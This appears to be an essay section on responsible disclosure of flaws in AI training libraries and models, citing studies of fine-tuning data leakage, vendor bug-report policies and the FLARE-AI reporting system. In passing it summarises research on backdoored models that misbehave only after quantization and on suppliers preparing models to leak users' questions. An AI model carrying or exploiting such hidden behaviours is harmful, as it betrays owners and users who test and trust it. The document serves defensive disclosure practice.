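TRL is a Hugging Face library for fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model with further training. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined a version that by default trained the model to reproduce users' questions as well as the answers. The paper showed that a dishonest supplier of the original model could prepare it to repeat those questions later. In a realistic test, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, with only the access an ordinary user of the fine-tuned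 model would have.

TRL worked as designed. The most direct fix would be to leave the questions out of the calculation, so the model learns only to produce the answers. Differential privacy also reduced the leak, but often made the model much less useful. In their ethics statement, the researchers argue that exposing the risk is better than leaving it undetected, but they don't mention telling TRL's developers.

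The usual way of testing a model can also mislead its owner. People often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on an ordinary computer. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once compressed with GGUF, the family of methods that Ollama and llama.cpp use. The compression contained no coding error. An owner who tested only the original would find nothing wrong, so it is sensible to test the compressed model that people will run.

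### Why a new release doesn't end the problem

If Opacus's maintainers turned on the secure generator by default, models already trained with the old default would be no more private. Their owners would have to retrain them and could not take back copies that others had already downloaded. Other developers may also have built on those copies. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and finds that 136 of them were the starting point for 419 others. A derived model doesn't necessarily inherit a flaw, so someone has to check whether it did.

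Version numbers don't help much in finding the affected models. A scanner can report which version of Opacus is installed on a computer today, but not which version trained a model last year or whether the secure generator was on. Even researchers can lose track. One paper that Wang and colleagues checked describes dividing by the expected batch size, but its published code installs a version of Opacus that divides by the actual batch size. An advisory for such a flaw would have to describe the affected training runs, including the settings and perhaps the size of the model and dataset, and model owners could use it only if they had kept records of their runs.

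Making a model more private or robust can also lower its accuracy or slow its training, whereas a maintainer can correct a careless file check without making the program worse at its job. Owners may reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Privacy matters less for a model trained on public text than for one trained on medical records, so a single new default won't suit everyone.

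A flaw in the learning method weakens the case for secrecy until a fix is ready, because a new default protects only the models that people train after installing it. Owners of existing models gain nothing by waiting for the release, but an early warning would let them restrict access or start retraining. The warning would also reach attackers, and some owners won't be able to act on it quickly. A short period of private notice to the maintainers therefore makes sense if they use it to prepare advice for those owners as well as a new default.

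### What people expected in 2018 and 2022

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers needed to report AI flaws privately at all, or whether everyone should instead presume that AI systems are vulnerable until shown otherwise. If private reports did make sense, they asked who should receive them, how long before publication, and what would count as a patch for an AI system.

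In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected most patches for such flaws to be partial and expensive. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. The winning entry in a competition to prevent this reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and required training on more than a billion additional images. Such changes still fooled the classifier more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided that fixing it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million to retrain the model.

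Lohn and Hoffman also thought it was dangerous to assume that every system is vulnerable. The British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. Applying the same reasoning to AI could leave users unaware of the risks they were taking. Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted disclosures to offer mitigations where no patch existed, and to inform users and their security staff as well as vendors.

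That advice has held up well. In the Opacus case, a public issue that only maintainers were likely to read did little for people who had already trained models. Lohn and Hoffman's advice on proofs of concept has held up less well. They wanted researchers to publish more of them, partly because attacks on AI models were unreliable outside the laboratory. An attack that recovers three-quarters of a private dataset is hard to dismiss as unreliable, and AI agents can now help people adapt a published demonstration. Their other reason, that owners of customised models may need a way to test for the flaw, is still good. A test that measures leakage on an owner's own data would do this better than a tool for extracting somebody else's.

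Many people now use models that a company runs for them, so one repair can protect every user at once. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that let someone watching encrypted traffic guess what a person was discussing with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined, and several never replied despite reminders. The researchers published in November. This flaw was easier to deal with than a training flaw because it lay in how the services sent their answers, so nobody had to retrain a model.

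### Which reports AI companies accept

A company may have no process for handling reports of flaws in a learning method. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. Of these vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

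The vendors fell into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors explained how to report AI flaws, although eight of them sent reporters to a separate channel without rewards. The 115 "silent" vendors accepted security reports but did not mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors either had no reporting channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refused reports about AI. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them, as Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has done.

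The policies that did mention AI treated different flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (working out private facts about training data) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (feeding a model unauthorised instructions) | 10 | 4 |
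| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers that the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors' policies rarely mentioned poisoning and inference attacks on learning methods, though those that did mostly accepted reports of them. Inference came up only five times in the policies of 264 vendors, so a researcher who finds a privacy flaw will usually have no rule to rely on.

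Companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms, the vendors most like the makers of AI libraries, did worst, with 68% having no disclosure channel. Gartner lists commercial products, so the study provides little evidence about volunteer projects, which may at least have a public issue tracker.

Some vendors refuse reports because they can't easily fix the flaw. OpenAI's policy described model safety issues as "not well suited" to a bug bounty, since they are not separate vulnerabilities that its staff can fix directly. That is a fair reason not to pay a bounty but a poor reason to refuse reports, because a company that can't repair a model can still warn its customers or limit what the model does. Piao and colleagues also recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use.

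### One report for many recipients

The *Whisper Leak* researchers worked with Microsoft's Security Response Center to notify the providers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a permanent system where coordination centres label each report and organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. The paper also calls for standard report forms and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

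Shayne Longpre and others argued in 2025 that people who report AI flaws face too many incompatible systems. They favoured a broad definition of a flaw that covers security problems, safety problems and other unwanted effects. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting system on this definition. They first compared 12 existing systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

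A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system tells the reporter which authorities to contact and doesn't process the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields, and the system turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and coordinators. By default, the system doesn't keep a copy.

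This would save reporters much work, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to many recipients also makes a leak more likely. A more basic limitation for training defaults is that the system can suggest recipients when a report names a particular model, but someone who finds an unsafe setting in a library may not know of any model trained with it. The team leaves to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. Until then, the reporter has to identify the library's maintainers. For TRL this would be easy, since Hugging Face worked with the team on FLARE-AI.

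### "This work targets no specific deployed system"

Researchers sometimes write a sentence like this to explain why they notified nobody. It can clarify that they experimented on their own models and did not break into anyone's service or expose a real person's data. Those facts matter, and they may also mean that no single company had an urgent problem to fix.

"No known system at risk" can mean only that nobody has looked, so it doesn't establish that nobody is at risk. Zhang and colleagues could truthfully have written it, because they attacked models they had trained themselves. Yet they named TRL, described it as popular and linked to the exact version. Its developers could have changed the default or added a warning whether or not anyone had found an exposed model.

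Researchers can often look for deployed systems instead of saying they had no particular system in mind. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that 3,757 of its 16,977 flagged models (22.1%) appeared in at least one GitHub repository. Another search found 657 of them in 1,239 Spaces, web applications that Hugging Face hosts. Such searches do miss some deployed systems.

There are papers for which the sentence is enough. A proof that every model of some kind must leak a little information has no maintainer to notify, and keeping it from the public would protect nobody. The excuse fails once the paper names a library whose default causes the problem. The researchers should then say whom they told, when, and what answer they received. If Quillnet, the invented library from the model advisory, also had an unsafe training default, their statement might read:

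> We attacked only models that we had trained ourselves. The setting is the default in Quillnet 3.2.0. We told the maintainers on 4 March, and on 20 March they added a warning but kept the default. We found 40 public projects that use the setting and wrote to the 12 that have released models. We did not look for private projects.
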